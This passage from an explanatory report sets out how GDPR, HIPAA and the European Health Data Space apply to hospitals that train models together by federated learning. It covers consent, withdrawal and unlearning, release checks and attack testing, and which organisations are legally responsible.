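| Care | Task in the public interest | Providing care or managing health services | Usually national law, and professional secrecy |
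| Research | Task in the public interest, or legitimate interests | Scientific research | National or EU law, and research safeguards |

IMY cautiously accepted the care route for local training in the Swedish pilot.

*Legitimate interests* is the basis for organisations that have a good reason to use data but no public task. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November 2026, set three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The organisation must need the data to pursue it, and the patients' interests must not outweigh it. Public hospitals cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so it matters mainly for companies and private institutes.

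Whether a hospital needs patient consent depends heavily on national law. The research condition in Article 9 can be used only if a national or EU law supports it, and each country may add its own conditions for health data. In a project across five countries, one hospital may be able to train a model under a research statute while another has to ask every patient for consent.

### Reusing care records for research

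The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) cover most of these questions. The Board adopted them on 15 April 2026 and, according to the EDPB's *118th Plenary meeting*, invited comments until 25 June. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

An organisation that wants to reuse personal data normally has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible, so a hospital can skip this check before training on records it collected for care. But the EDPB says that the hospital still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 condition. If it collected the records for a task in the public interest, the same basis will often cover the research. If it relied on consent or a legal obligation, it may need a new basis.

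The presumption applies only to genuine research. The draft lists six signs of it:

- a methodical approach;
- ethical standards;
- results that others can verify;
- independence;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute something new to science.

A project with all six can be presumed to be research, but if any is missing, the people running it have to justify the claim. The EDPB's short guide, *Scientific research* (2026), contrasts research with "purely an internal data analytics exercise". Five hospitals that train a readmission model have a good case if they follow a protocol and publish how well the model works, but a much weaker one if managers run the same code to plan next winter's beds.

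The Digital Omnibus may change this test. It would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). In late November, Science Europe was still asking for changes to that definition before negotiations began (*Position Statement Digital Omnibus*).

Article 89 of the GDPR also requires safeguards for research, whatever the legal basis. Researchers must use anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data if possible. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. The EDPB lists other possible safeguards, including ethics review, homomorphic encryption and federated databases. A federated design can therefore help a project meet the safeguard requirement, but it doesn't replace pseudonymisation.

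### Does consent to "research at this hospital" cover the project?

A patient's signature on a research form may not amount to consent under the GDPR. Ethics rules often require people to agree to take part in a study, but the EDPB treats that agreement as separate from consent to the use of personal data, which has to meet the GDPR's own standards. A hospital also cannot make treatment conditional on consent to unrelated research.

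The draft describes two ways of asking for consent. With *broad consent*, a patient agrees to a field of research, such as cancer research, before anyone has planned the individual projects. With *dynamic consent*, the hospital asks again as each project or stage becomes known. A form that mentions only "scientific research" is too vague for either.

One of the Board's examples is close to federated learning. Several university hospitals make pseudonymised treatment records available through a federated database, and patients give broad consent covering a list of medical disciplines. An ethics committee reviews each project, and patients can read about every project on a website or subscribe to a newsletter. Hospitals add new records for five years and then ask the patient for consent again, though they may keep using the older records for a stated period afterwards.

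Consent to "research at this hospital" is much narrower. A lawyer could argue that it covers local training, since that takes place at the hospital. But the patient probably expected the hospital's staff to do the research for the hospital's own purposes. The Board's test is whether a project stays within the agreed field and the patient's reasonable expectations. Training a model for four other hospitals and a university probably fails that test, and would fail more clearly if a company were going to sell the model.

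The hospital could look for another legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, but the wording of the consent form may still bind it. The EDPB says that an organisation that promises to respect consent as a safeguard must keep that promise, even when consent is not its legal basis. The hospital should therefore state in new forms that it may train models together with other organisations, and for what kind of research.

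### Permission in the United States

HIPAA gives an American hospital three main ways to train on identifiable records.

The most direct route is *authorisation*, HIPAA's term for a patient's signed permission. It must describe the information, the purpose, and who may disclose and receive it. It can cover future research if it describes that research clearly enough for the patient to expect it. But collecting thousands of signatures is slow, and patients who have died or moved away can't sign.

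For research, an ethics committee (an *institutional review board*) or a similar *privacy board* can waive authorisation. The board must find that:

- the project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against improper reuse;
- the researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
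- they could not practicably do it without PHI.

Federated learning helps with the first finding, because fewer people handle the records. It may make the last finding harder to make. If the model would work just as well on de-identified records, the board has no reason to grant a waiver.

The hospital needs neither a patient's signature nor a waiver for *health care operations*, which include assessing and improving the quality of care. Work whose main purpose is to produce *generalisable knowledge* does not qualify, because it is research.

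Federated projects are hard to classify under this rule. If the five hospitals want to reduce their own readmissions, that sounds like quality improvement, even if the model "generalises" to new patients, because the word means something different in machine learning. If they mainly want to find out whether federated training works for heart failure, so that others can adopt it, they are doing research. Many projects have both aims. According to HHS's office for research protections, a plan to publish doesn't settle the question, since hospitals also publish accounts of quality work. Calling a project quality improvement avoids a good deal of paperwork, so the hospitals should record their main purpose before they start.

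The choice also affects who may receive an update that counts as PHI. A hospital may disclose PHI for another hospital's quality work only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient, which won't be true for most patients in a federated project. But HIPAA lets a contractor combine PHI from several hospitals to analyse their operations, which suits an aggregator under contract to all five.

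### The European opt-out

An EU regulation adopted in 2025 created the *European Health Data Space*, a system for sharing health records. One part covers *secondary use*, meaning uses other than the patient's own care. Hospitals and others that hold health data will have to make it available to researchers and companies that get a permit from a national body. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms as part of health research.

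Nobody has to ask patients for consent, but patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that decision. An opt-out prevents the use of a patient's identifiable records under permits granted afterwards, but not under permits already granted. Countries may allow certain public bodies to use the records despite an opt-out, for example for important public-interest research, if those bodies can't get the data another way.

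Under the regulation as adopted, the opt-out applies from 26 March 2029, when most of the rules on secondary use start, so a patient in a federated project in 2026 can't use it yet. The duty to share some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, starts on 26 March 2031.

Even after 2029, the opt-out will cover only secondary use under the regulation. If five hospitals train on their own records under national research law, without a permit, a patient's opt-out will not automatically exclude that patient's records, though many patients will probably assume it does. The hospitals could avoid this misunderstanding by respecting the opt-out anyway, and the EDPB suggests an unconditional right to object as a possible safeguard.

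### What patients must be told

The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients why it uses their data, on what legal basis, for how long, and who will receive the data. The hospital may name the recipients or describe them by category. After *SRB*, the recipients include the aggregator whenever the updates are personal data from the hospital's perspective.

A hospital that wants to reuse care records for research must inform patients before training starts, early enough for them to object. The GDPR lets organisations that obtained data from someone else skip individual notices if these would take disproportionate effort, but a hospital generally can't use this exception for information it collected from the patient. The EDPB's draft does, however, accept public notices, such as posters in clinics and advertisements in local media, if the hospital has no contact details and can't reasonably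 get them. Deleting the contact details on purpose doesn't help, because this may itself breach the duty to be transparent.

Federated projects often change after they start. If the notice said that "other university hospitals" would receive updates, the project can normally add another university hospital without a new notice. The hospital should write to patients again if an unexpected kind of partner joins, such as a technology company, particularly if that partner is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

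According to the EDPB, patients should not get the impression that their data will be anonymous when it will only be pseudonymised. Telling them that "only anonymous parameters leave the hospital" is therefore risky unless someone has tested whether the updates reveal patient data. It would be more accurate to say that the hospital sends out numbers calculated from their records, that these might in rare cases reveal something about a patient, and that it may not be possible to remove a patient's influence from a finished model.

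American patients may get less information in advance. But if a hospital discloses PHI under a waiver, patients can ask for an accounting of the disclosure, which they can't do when the disclosure is for health care operations.

### Does withdrawal affect only one hospital?

A patient's withdrawal from a federated project concerns more than the patient's own hospital. Only that hospital has the record and can delete it from its training file, but the other sites share a model that was trained partly on that record.

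In the averaging example near the start, hospital A sent a weight of 0.40, hospital B sent 0.80, and the average was 0.50. Suppose that without one particular patient's data, A would have sent 0.36, and the average would have been 0.47. One patient in 3,000 would normally change the weight far less.

Hospital B starts the next round from the average. If its training always moves the weight halfway to 1.00, as it did from 0.60 to 0.80, B now sends 0.75. Without hospital A's patient, B would have sent 0.735. B's update therefore depends partly on someone it has never treated, and deleting the record at hospital A doesn't remove that influence.

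The timing of the withdrawal matters because later training can reduce the patient's effect on the model. Suppose the patient withdraws after the first round, and hospital A's training also moves the weight halfway to a fixed value. The difference the patient made then halves in every later round, from 0.03 to about 0.00003 after ten more. The effect may not shrink this steadily in a large network, which can store an unusual record in weights that later training hardly changes. If the patient withdraws after the last round, the effect doesn't shrink because there is no further training.

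After a hospital erases a patient's data, the aggregator may still have old updates, and every participating hospital still has the finished model. If the updates contain personal data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires the hospital to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Making a model forget

The surest way to remove a patient's influence is to discard the model and train a new one without the patient's record. This could take the five hospitals a lot of computing time. Suppose 1% of their 15,000 patients withdraw in a year, and each training run takes 10.5 hours, as it did for Sharma and colleagues' small network. Retraining after each of the 150 withdrawals would take about 66 days of computing. Retraining once a month would take a little over five days a year, but some patients would wait weeks for their influence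 to be removed. Every run also requires all the hospitals to be online and to send out a new series of updates.

*Federated unlearning* tries to produce nearly the same model for less work. Common methods include:

- *Gradient ascent*, which runs training backwards by changing the weights so that the model's error on the withdrawn record increases.
- *Replay*, in which the aggregator takes the updates it saved during training and corrects them to approximate what they would have been without the record.
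- *Distillation*, which trains the model to answer as a deliberately less knowledgeable "teacher" would on the withdrawn records.

The remaining sites then usually train for a few more rounds to repair any damage.

Each method has a privacy drawback. Gradient ascent needs the withdrawn record, so the hospital can't delete it straight away. Replay needs an archive of individual updates, which may contain personal data about every other patient. Secure aggregation would prevent the aggregator from having such an archive. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) adds that indirect information like these updates may not capture the deleted data's full effect on the model, so the forgetting may be incomplete.

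*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods with full retraining on 16 medical datasets. One test divided blood cell images among 20 simulated hospitals, one of which then left. The table shows how well the model still classified the remaining hospitals' images, how fast the unlearning step was, and how well a membership inference attack worked afterwards. In the last column, 0.5 means the attacker did no better than guessing.

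| Method | Images classified correctly | Speed compared with retraining | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 60.4% | 1 | |
| Gradient ascent | 7.3% | 21.9 times as fast | not given |
| FedEraser (replay) | 65.1% | 0.6 times as fast | 0.557 |
| FedRecovery (replay with added noise) | 61.5% | 14.9 times as fast | 0.572 |
| FedQUIT (distillation) | 61.4% | 24.5 times as fast | 0.455 |

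Gradient ascent destroyed the model, and FedEraser took longer than starting again. FedRecovery and FedQUIT were fast and kept the model accurate.

Results on everyday photographs don't reliably predict results on medical images. *FedCARE* (2026) reports that accuracy was 82.21% after a method removed individual photographs, compared with 82.52% after retraining. When Chen and Shu used the same method to remove a whole class of blood cell, accuracy on the remaining images was 27.3%, compared with 64.0% after retraining. Part of the gap comes from the difference in task, because removing a whole class is harder than removing scattered images.

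### Checking that it worked

A model can be as accurate as one retrained without a departed hospital's data and still retain traces of that data. In another of Chen and Shu's tests, which involved outlining polyps in bowel images, FedRecovery's model performed almost exactly like the retrained one, both on the departed hospital's images and on everyone else's. Yet the membership attack scored 0.770. Accuracy didn't show whether the hospital's influence had been removed, because even a model that had never trained on its images could outline the polyps in them well.

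Whether a test detects traces of removed data also depends on the attack used. On the classification datasets, an older attack that treats all images alike found almost nothing, while one tailored to each image found traces of the removed blood-cell images after several unlearning methods. A hospital that ran only the older attack could have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

Chen and Shu count FedQUIT's attack score of 0.455 as matching retraining, which seems generous. An attacker who knew to reverse every guess would score 0.545, nearly as high as the attack on FedEraser scored.

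This kind of check has a practical problem, because Chen and Shu calibrated their attack against retrained models, and a project that has already retrained its model does not need unlearning. The five hospitals could still do the comparison once, before the project starts, to choose a method. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes a wider gap, which is that neither the organisation running the system nor the participants can easily verify that an approximate method has removed the data's influence. Goswami and Islam (2026), in *PrivEraserVerify*, offer a method with built-in verification, tested partly on medical data. It is at most two to three times as fast as retraining, so verification seems to use up much of the time saved.

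None of these figures shows how well unlearning works for one patient. Chen and Shu's "withdrawn patient" test removed a random 10% of the images at every site. A single patient's effect on the model is much smaller and harder to measure, except perhaps when the patient is very unusual.

Unlearning can also expose the patient it is meant to protect. Anyone who has both the old and new versions of the model can compare them, and much of the difference may come from the withdrawn patient's data. Removing several patients at once or deleting every copy of the old version makes this harder.

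### When does the law require removal?

Under the GDPR, training that was lawful when it took place stays lawful after a patient withdraws consent, but the hospital must stop using the patient's data from then on. According to the EDPB, it must also erase or anonymise the data unless another legal basis justifies keeping them. This duty clearly covers the training file, but it covers saved updates and the finished model only if they still contain personal data about the patient.

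If the finished model is anonymous, the hospitals don't have to make it unlearn any patient's record. According to the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, they would need to be able to show that the model is anonymous for every patient. If they can't, they should expect to retrain the model, make it unlearn the record, or stop using it. Good evidence of anonymity could therefore save a project far more work than a fast unlearning method.

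Patients have no consent to withdraw if the hospital relied on the public interest or legitimate interests as its legal basis. They can instead object for reasons connected with their own situation. The EDPB gives the example of someone with a rare disease who might be recognisable even in pseudonymised data. The hospital can refuse if it strictly needs that patient's data for research in the public interest. If it accepts the objection, it should normally also erase the data if the patient asks.

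The right to erasure also has a research exception, which applies only when erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB considers this unlikely for one patient among many, and more likely when a study has few participants and each one matters. A project with 15,000 patients could hardly claim to need one particular training record, while a project with 40 rare-disease patients might. The concern is that an attacker could also recognise those 40 patients most easily.

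The draft doesn't discuss whether the cost of retraining can count as serious impairment. The five hospitals could argue that stopping to retrain after every request would make their research unworkable. A regulator might answer that the hospitals chose a design that makes erasure expensive and could have planned for withdrawals. The hospitals would have a stronger case if they had promised in advance to leave withdrawn patients out of every later round and to retrain on fixed dates. Even so, the exception may not be enough after a patient withdraws consent, because the hospital still needs a legal basis for keeping the data.

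HIPAA is much less demanding. A patient can revoke an authorisation in writing, but this doesn't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. HHS also lets researchers keep using information already collected if they need it to preserve the study's integrity. If a board waived authorisation, or the hospital trained the model as part of its health care operations, the patient has no authorisation to revoke. HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure, so an American hospital will rarely have to remove a patient from a trained model unless a state law or its own consent form requires it.

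## Can the finished model be released, sold or exported?

The GDPR does not stop hospitals from releasing, selling or exporting a finished model that is anonymous for everyone who could obtain it. If the model is not anonymous, anyone who receives a copy is also receiving patients' health data, so the hospitals need a legal basis for sharing the model and the recipient needs one for using it. Projects that train on records obtained through the European Health Data Space face a further check before the model can leave the secure processing environment.

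### Why release needs its own assessment

Thousands of strangers can obtain a published model, keep it indefinitely and query it as often as they like, whereas only a few known organisations receive the updates.

Suppose one person in 1,000 is both able and willing to attack the model. If 20 hospital employees have access, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them is such a person. If 5,000 people download it, the chance is over 99%. The hospitals also can't recall those copies when someone invents a better attack.

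The EDPB says in Opinion 28/2024 that a regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, and may expect different levels of testing for each. It also wants regulators to consider people who were never meant to have the model. Five hospitals that decide to publish their model therefore can't simply reuse an assessment written for their own use.

The finished model is safer than the updates in one respect. Someone who has only the final weights doesn't know what any hospital sent in any round, so they can't directly use gradient inversion, though they can still attempt membership inference and model inversion. Jacquemin (2025), writing about a federated project on cancer in adolescents and young adults, notes that people usually consider aggregated results anonymous, but that results for rare diseases may not be, because there are so few patients.

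### Permits and secure environments

Under the European Health Data Space regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, a national *health data access body* will decide who gets a permit to reuse health records. Applicants must explain their purpose, which records they need and why anonymous data would not be enough. The access body has three months to decide, the hospitals then have three months to supply the records, and the access body has two more to make them available. The total is eight months, or 14 if the access body and the hospitals both need their three-month extensions.

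The permit holder works on the records in a *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system that only people named in the permit can enter. The system's operator logs what they do. The records are pseudonymised unless anonymous ones would serve the purpose.

Under the regulation, a hospital will normally have to supply a copy of its records to an environment outside the hospital, whereas in federated learning the records usually stay in the hospital. The main exception is for a *trusted health data holder*, an organisation that its country has approved to give access through its own secure environment. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani point out that the regulation neither defines federated networks nor uses the term, although the system resembles one because it has no single European database.

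Hospitals that train on their own records under national law, without a permit, do not have to follow these download rules, but they must still comply with the GDPR.

### Do trained weights count as non-personal data?

Under Article 73, permit holders may download only non-personal health data from a secure environment, and the access body must review what they ask to download. Extracting personal data can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the holder from the system for up to five years.

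The article gives anonymised statistics as an example of what may leave, but does not mention model weights. Trained weights can probably leave if and only if they are anonymous under the GDPR's test. Weights can encode patients' records, and Article 61 separately requires a project's results to contain only anonymous data. For these reasons, a company would have a weak argument if it claimed that weights are software, not health data, and that the access body therefore has nothing to review.

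The review will be difficult because nobody can find a patient by reading 1.66 million weights, whereas an official can check a table of results for a cell that describes only one patient. The access body will need attack tests and staff who can judge their quality.

A model that fails must stay in the environment, where it is of little use for treating patients because only people named in the permit can log in. A permit lasts at most ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more, and the operator must delete the health data in the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. That presumably includes the model's weights if they contain personal health data.

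### Training across several countries

TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the Health Data Space, has published a technical specification for secure environments. In it, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, propose how federated learning could work:

1. The project obtains a permit that covers all the data and authorises federated computing, with approval from the access body in each country involved.
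2. The secure environments train locally and send their updates to a lead environment, which combines them.
3. The updates stay within this network of trusted environments, because it is hard to show that they are anonymous.
4. When training ends, an access body assesses the privacy risk and decides whether the permit holder may take the finished model out.

Under this arrangement, officials don't have to review every update as a download. With five environments and 50 rounds, they would otherwise have 250 updates to review, and training would have to stop after each round for the checks. In a Dutch specification, Health-RI likewise considers a trusted network essential for federated learning.

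This arrangement gives researchers less freedom. A university could not run the aggregator on its own server outside the network, though it might in an ordinary federated project. Lehväslaiho and colleagues require users to log in to a secure environment to start the training and export the results, and rule out the external control programs that federated projects usually use. An environment's operator may also insist on differential privacy.

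Article 73 does not specify which country's access body should review a model trained in several countries. The body responsible for the lead environment is the obvious choice, but it can't test the model on patients whose records are in other countries. A model might be safe for 20,000 patients in one country and still reveal something about 40 patients in another. It would be sensible for each environment to test the model on its own patients and for the permit to state in advance what happens if the model fails any of these tests.

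The regulation also allows the Commission to provide a single secure environment for data from two or more countries if they ask for it. Centralising the data this way would make the final tests much easier, but it would give up the main advantage of federated learning. An explanatory passage in the regulation favours "bringing questions to data instead of moving those data" whenever possible. This encourages federated learning, but Lehväslaiho and colleagues confirm that access bodies don't have to offer it.

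### Selling and exporting the model

A company can get a permit to develop a product, including an AI system, if the work is a type of health research the regulation allows. It may not use the data for advertising, making decisions about job offers, or setting less favourable insurance terms.

These bans may not cover everyone who later buys the model. Suppose a company sells the readmission model to an insurer, which uses it to raise premiums for people likely to return to hospital. The bans apply to using health data obtained through a permit, and the insurer never had a permit or saw any records. It could argue that it uses only an anonymous model and its customers' own details. The hospitals or the company would be wise to prohibit such uses in the licence, although a licence won't bind someone who obtains a leaked copy.

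Permit holders must also publish the "results or output" of their project within 18 months of finishing the work. Article 61 doesn't specify whether this includes the model's weights. A company that plans to sell its model will want to publish only a description of the method and how well it worked, which is probably a reasonable reading of the article. If the access body disagreed, the company might have to publish the weights it planned to sell, so it should settle the point before training.

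An anonymous model can still require extra protection when it is exported. Article 88 treats some non-personal health data as "highly sensitive" when an access body makes them available to a permit holder outside the EU. This applies if someone might re-identify patients by means beyond those reasonably likely to be used, for example because there are few patients or because technology is expected to improve soon. A model trained on 40 patients with a rare disease could easily fall into this category. The Commission is to set out the protective measures in a separate act.

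Article 88 covers data made available to permit holders, official participants and international organisations outside the EU, but it does not clearly cover an anonymous model that a European company downloads and then sells to an American company.

### What applies now

None of these permit and download rules applies yet. The main dates are:

- *26 March 2027*: countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have adopted detailed requirements for secure environments, permit forms and the network that connects countries.
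- *26 March 2029*: most of the rules on reuse start to apply, together with those detailed requirements.
- *26 March 2035*: the provision that lets countries outside the EU join the network starts to apply.

The detailed requirements will be binding. forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reports that the Commission has asked for comments on a draft covering the network's technical requirements.

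The TEHDAS2 specification is only expert advice, written in the hope of influencing the Commission. It came out on 5 June 2026, the same day as guidance on privacy safeguards, according to TEHDAS2's *WP7 Safe and secure processing*. Lehväslaiho and colleagues describe their requirements for federated computing as tentative, so a hospital that builds a system around them now may have to change it.

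### If one of ten hospitals had no legal basis

Suppose ten hospitals with 3,000 patients each train a model together, and a regulator then finds that one had no legal basis for using its records because its patients had consented only to research by its own staff. The other nine used their own records lawfully, but the model was trained on the records of all 30,000 patients.

Opinion 28/2024 covers three situations in which a model was trained without a legal basis. It does not cover other breaches, such as failing to inform patients.

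*The same organisation keeps using the model.* The tenth hospital is in this position if the model still contains personal data. The regulator can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the records it used unlawfully. If erasing only part of the training data is impossible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. The regulator must choose a proportionate measure, considering the risk to patients, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data involved, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible.

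Deleting the tenth hospital's training file would not remove its patients' influence from the model, and deleting all ten files would be excessive because the other nine are lawful. The most proportionate order would probably be to stop using the model and retrain it with those nine hospitals, which have 90% of the patients. National law may be stricter. For example, the EDPB cites an Italian rule that data processed in breach of data protection law cannot be used.

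*Another organisation uses the model.* This case may cover a company that buys the model, and also the other nine hospitals unless they are joint controllers with the tenth. The opinion expects an organisation that acquires a model to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A company buying this federation's model should ask for each hospital's legal basis separately, because a general assurance from the aggregator could hide the fact that one hospital had none. The check should be more thorough when the model poses a greater risk to patients.

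Under the EU's AI Act, a company that buys a high-risk AI system will also receive a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. The seller writes this declaration itself, so regulators can take it into account but need not accept it as proof.

*If the model is anonymous before anyone uses it*, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. All ten hospitals could keep using the model and could sell it, but they would have to show that it is anonymous for every patient, including the tenth hospital's. The regulator could still punish the tenth hospital for the training, and the GDPR would still cover any new patients' details that doctors enter into the model.

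One objection to this last position is that an organisation could train on records it had no right to use, make the model anonymous, and keep the benefit. The risk of a fine discourages this, but a valuable model could be worth more than the fine. On the other hand, destroying an anonymous model would do little to protect the patients whose records were used, and could deprive other patients of a useful tool. The opinion also preserves regulators' powers over the original training, which leaves some doubt about whether a regulator could still order the model deleted.

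### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been stricter about models built from improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had obtained from Facebook users by deception, along with any algorithms derived even partly from that data. In 2021 Everalbum, which had kept photos from closed accounts, agreed to delete facial recognition models trained on its users' photos.

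The case closest to health care is from 2022. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected information from children through its weight-loss app Kurbo without proper parental consent. It agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from them. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar deletion requirement in 2023 over its use of facial recognition in its shops.

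These orders were meant to stop companies from keeping the benefit of data they should not have had, whether or not anyone could extract personal data from the algorithms. An FTC order might therefore require a company to delete an anonymous model that could stay in use under the European opinion. Wording like that in the Cambridge Analytica order would also cover the ten-hospital model, because that model was derived partly from the tenth hospital's records. The other nine hospitals could presumably train a new one.

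Hospitals face less risk than these cases suggest. The FTC's general consumer protection powers do not cover most nonprofits, which include many American hospitals, and HHS usually enforces HIPAA with fines and negotiated corrective plans. A for-profit aggregator or app company is more exposed. The companies in the last three cases settled, so those cases are weak evidence of how a court would rule if a company fought such an order.

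A deletion order works poorly once a model is public, because it can bind the company that built the model but not the thousands of people who have downloaded it.

An American hospital that wants to sell a model should first find out whether the weights are PHI, since HIPAA generally forbids selling PHI without the patients' authorisation. If the hospital uses Expert Determination and plans to publish the weights, the expert has to consider anyone who might download them rather than a few known recipients.

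### Releasing weights or offering a query service

The hospitals could keep the weights on their own server and let others submit a patient's details to get a prediction. They could then limit the number of queries, log who makes them, and replace the model if a patient withdraws or a new attack appears.

A query service does not necessarily keep the weights secret, though. Take the simple readmission model from the Swedish example, which calculates

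score = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.1 × days in hospital

and converts the score into a probability. An outsider who knows only the form of the model makes three queries:

| Age | Days in hospital | Probability returned | Score worked out from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.74% | −3 |
| 80 | 0 | 11.92% | −2 |
| 60 | 10 | 11.92% | −2 |

Twenty extra years add 1 to the score, so the weight for age is 0.05. Ten extra days also add 1, so the weight for days is 0.1. Subtracting 60 × 0.05 from −3 gives the constant, −6. The outsider now has the whole model. A 15-variable model of this kind would take 16 queries to copy, so a limit of 100 a day would not protect it. Returning only "low", "medium" or "high" risk would make copying harder. A large neural network is also much harder to copy exactly.

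A query service does not make the model itself anonymous either. The organisation running the service still has the weights, and someone could steal them. The EDPB notes that measures such as output filters may reduce what someone can learn from queries without affecting what they could extract from the weights, and it wants anonymity assessments to consider direct access to the model too.

The service also creates a new flow of patient data, because a hospital that uses it has to send its patients' details to the operator. A hospital that downloads the weights can make predictions on its own computers. If a thousand hospitals used the service, the operator could receive far more patient records than the project trained on.

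If a model passes strict tests, releasing its weights may be better for privacy overall. A query service makes more sense when the remaining risk is modest but the hospitals are not confident enough to publish the weights. The hospitals could also license the weights to a few named hospitals, which would keep new patients' details local and limit who can attack the model.

### Checks before release

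A hospital or access body could check a finished model in this order:

1. *Look for stored records.* Some models contain them by design. A *nearest-neighbour* model, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new patient with the actual patients it was trained on, so releasing it means releasing their records. A decision tree can have a branch that describes just one patient. The files that come with a language model may include a vocabulary list with patients' surnames in it.
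2. *Confirm how the model was made.* Someone should review the code and verify that the file for release came from the approved training run, with the promised protections switched on.
3. *Compare familiar and unfamiliar patients.* If the AUC is 0.79 for patients in the training data and 0.72 for similar patients left out of it, the model has probably memorised some details.
4. *Run the known attacks.* The EDPB lists membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction, and attempts to make a model repeat its training data. For a language model, testers can add invented patients to the training notes and see whether the model later reproduces them.
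5. *Test the way the model will be released.* A model for publication needs attacks that use the weights, while a query service also needs tests with many repeated queries.

The results should include separate figures for unusual patients. Suppose a membership attack flags 1% of people who were not in the training data. Among a hospital's 3,000 training patients, it flags 10 of the 50 on dialysis and 30 of the other 2,950. The overall rate of 1.3% looks harmless, but the rate for dialysis patients is 20%.

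In a federated project, no single organisation has all the records needed for these tests. Each hospital has to run them on its own patients' records, including some left out of training for comparison, and report the results to the others. The hospitals should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, because one hospital may find a problem after the other nine have already announced the release.

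## Who is legally responsible, and does sending updates abroad count as a data transfer?

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides how to use patients' data, so an organisation that never sees a record can still be responsible for training on it. Sending an update out of Europe is a data transfer only if the update is personal data. American law assigns different roles, and since 2025 it has limited the data that organisations linked to certain countries may receive, even if it is de-identified.

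### Who decides what

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts readmissions. A university designs it, and a company runs the aggregator. The hospitals and the university agree on the purpose, the patients to include, the variables and the architecture. The company averages the updates as they instruct.

The three hospitals are probably joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR, because the model needs the same inputs at every hospital and no hospital could have chosen them alone. The university is probably a joint controller too.

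| Organisation | Likely role | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | Joint controller | Only giving access for someone else's study could make it a separate controller |
| University | Joint controller | Only writing software to the hospitals' specification would probably give it no GDPR role |
| Company | Processor | Using the updates for its own purposes would make it a controller |

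Small changes can alter these roles. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani point out that hospitals may become joint controllers by agreeing on common rules for access to their data, or on how to collect and prepare the data. For example, an agreement to record length of stay in days improves the model, but it is also evidence that the hospitals make decisions jointly. Researchers who use the data for their own purposes are typically independent controllers, though this may change if they share scientific goals with the hospitals.

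### Responsible without seeing a record

The university could be a joint controller even if it never receives any patient data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook, which collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The CJEU still held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, because it had created the page and helped choose the criteria for the statistics. The EDPB cites the case in its draft anonymisation guidelines to show that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data.

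The university has at least as much influence as that company had, since it helps choose which parts of each patient's record the hospitals use. However, in *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that an organisation is a joint controller only for the operations it helps decide. The university therefore shares responsibility for the training, but not for how hospital B keeps its ordinary medical records.

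Joint controllers must agree on who does what and make the main points of that agreement available to patients. Whatever they agree, a patient can take a request to any of them. If unlawful training harms a patient, each controller involved may have to pay the full compensation unless it proves that it was not responsible at all. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares from them.

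Sharing responsibility this way protects patients, but it can lead each partner to assume another is dealing with a problem. Lawmakers also found the roles difficult to define. According to Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani, the original proposal for the European Health Data Space made data users and the bodies granting permits joint controllers. The final text instead makes each organisation a controller for its own part of the process.

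### When the aggregator is a processor

To be a processor, the company needs a written contract with the hospitals and must follow their documented instructions. It can choose technical details such as the type of server, but not which data to use, who receives them or how long to keep them.

If the company keeps old updates to improve the software it sells to other customers, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The hospitals could easily miss permission for this in a standard clause about "service improvement", so they should look for such a clause before signing.

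Hospitals sometimes let a central committee decide which researchers may use the network. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani note that such a committee could be a controller itself or a processor for the hospitals, depending on its powers.

### A network across five countries

*Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that connected six sites in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia. The members considered themselves joint controllers because they decided the network's purposes and means together.

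Although the members were joint controllers, each had to follow its own country's law and obtain its own administrative or ethics approvals, because no harmonised European rules for such a network were yet in force. Chomutare and colleagues describe this as a cycle, because some legal questions came up repeatedly during the project. The permit rules of the European Health Data Space won't apply until 2029, so a similar network would face much the same problem today.

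The network also adopted a code of conduct that made each member responsible for complying with its own country's law and for the quality of its data. Cost was another obstacle, because each site needed legal, clinical and technical staff, and members spent a lot of time on problems such as firewalls. They said their funding was "not nearly enough".

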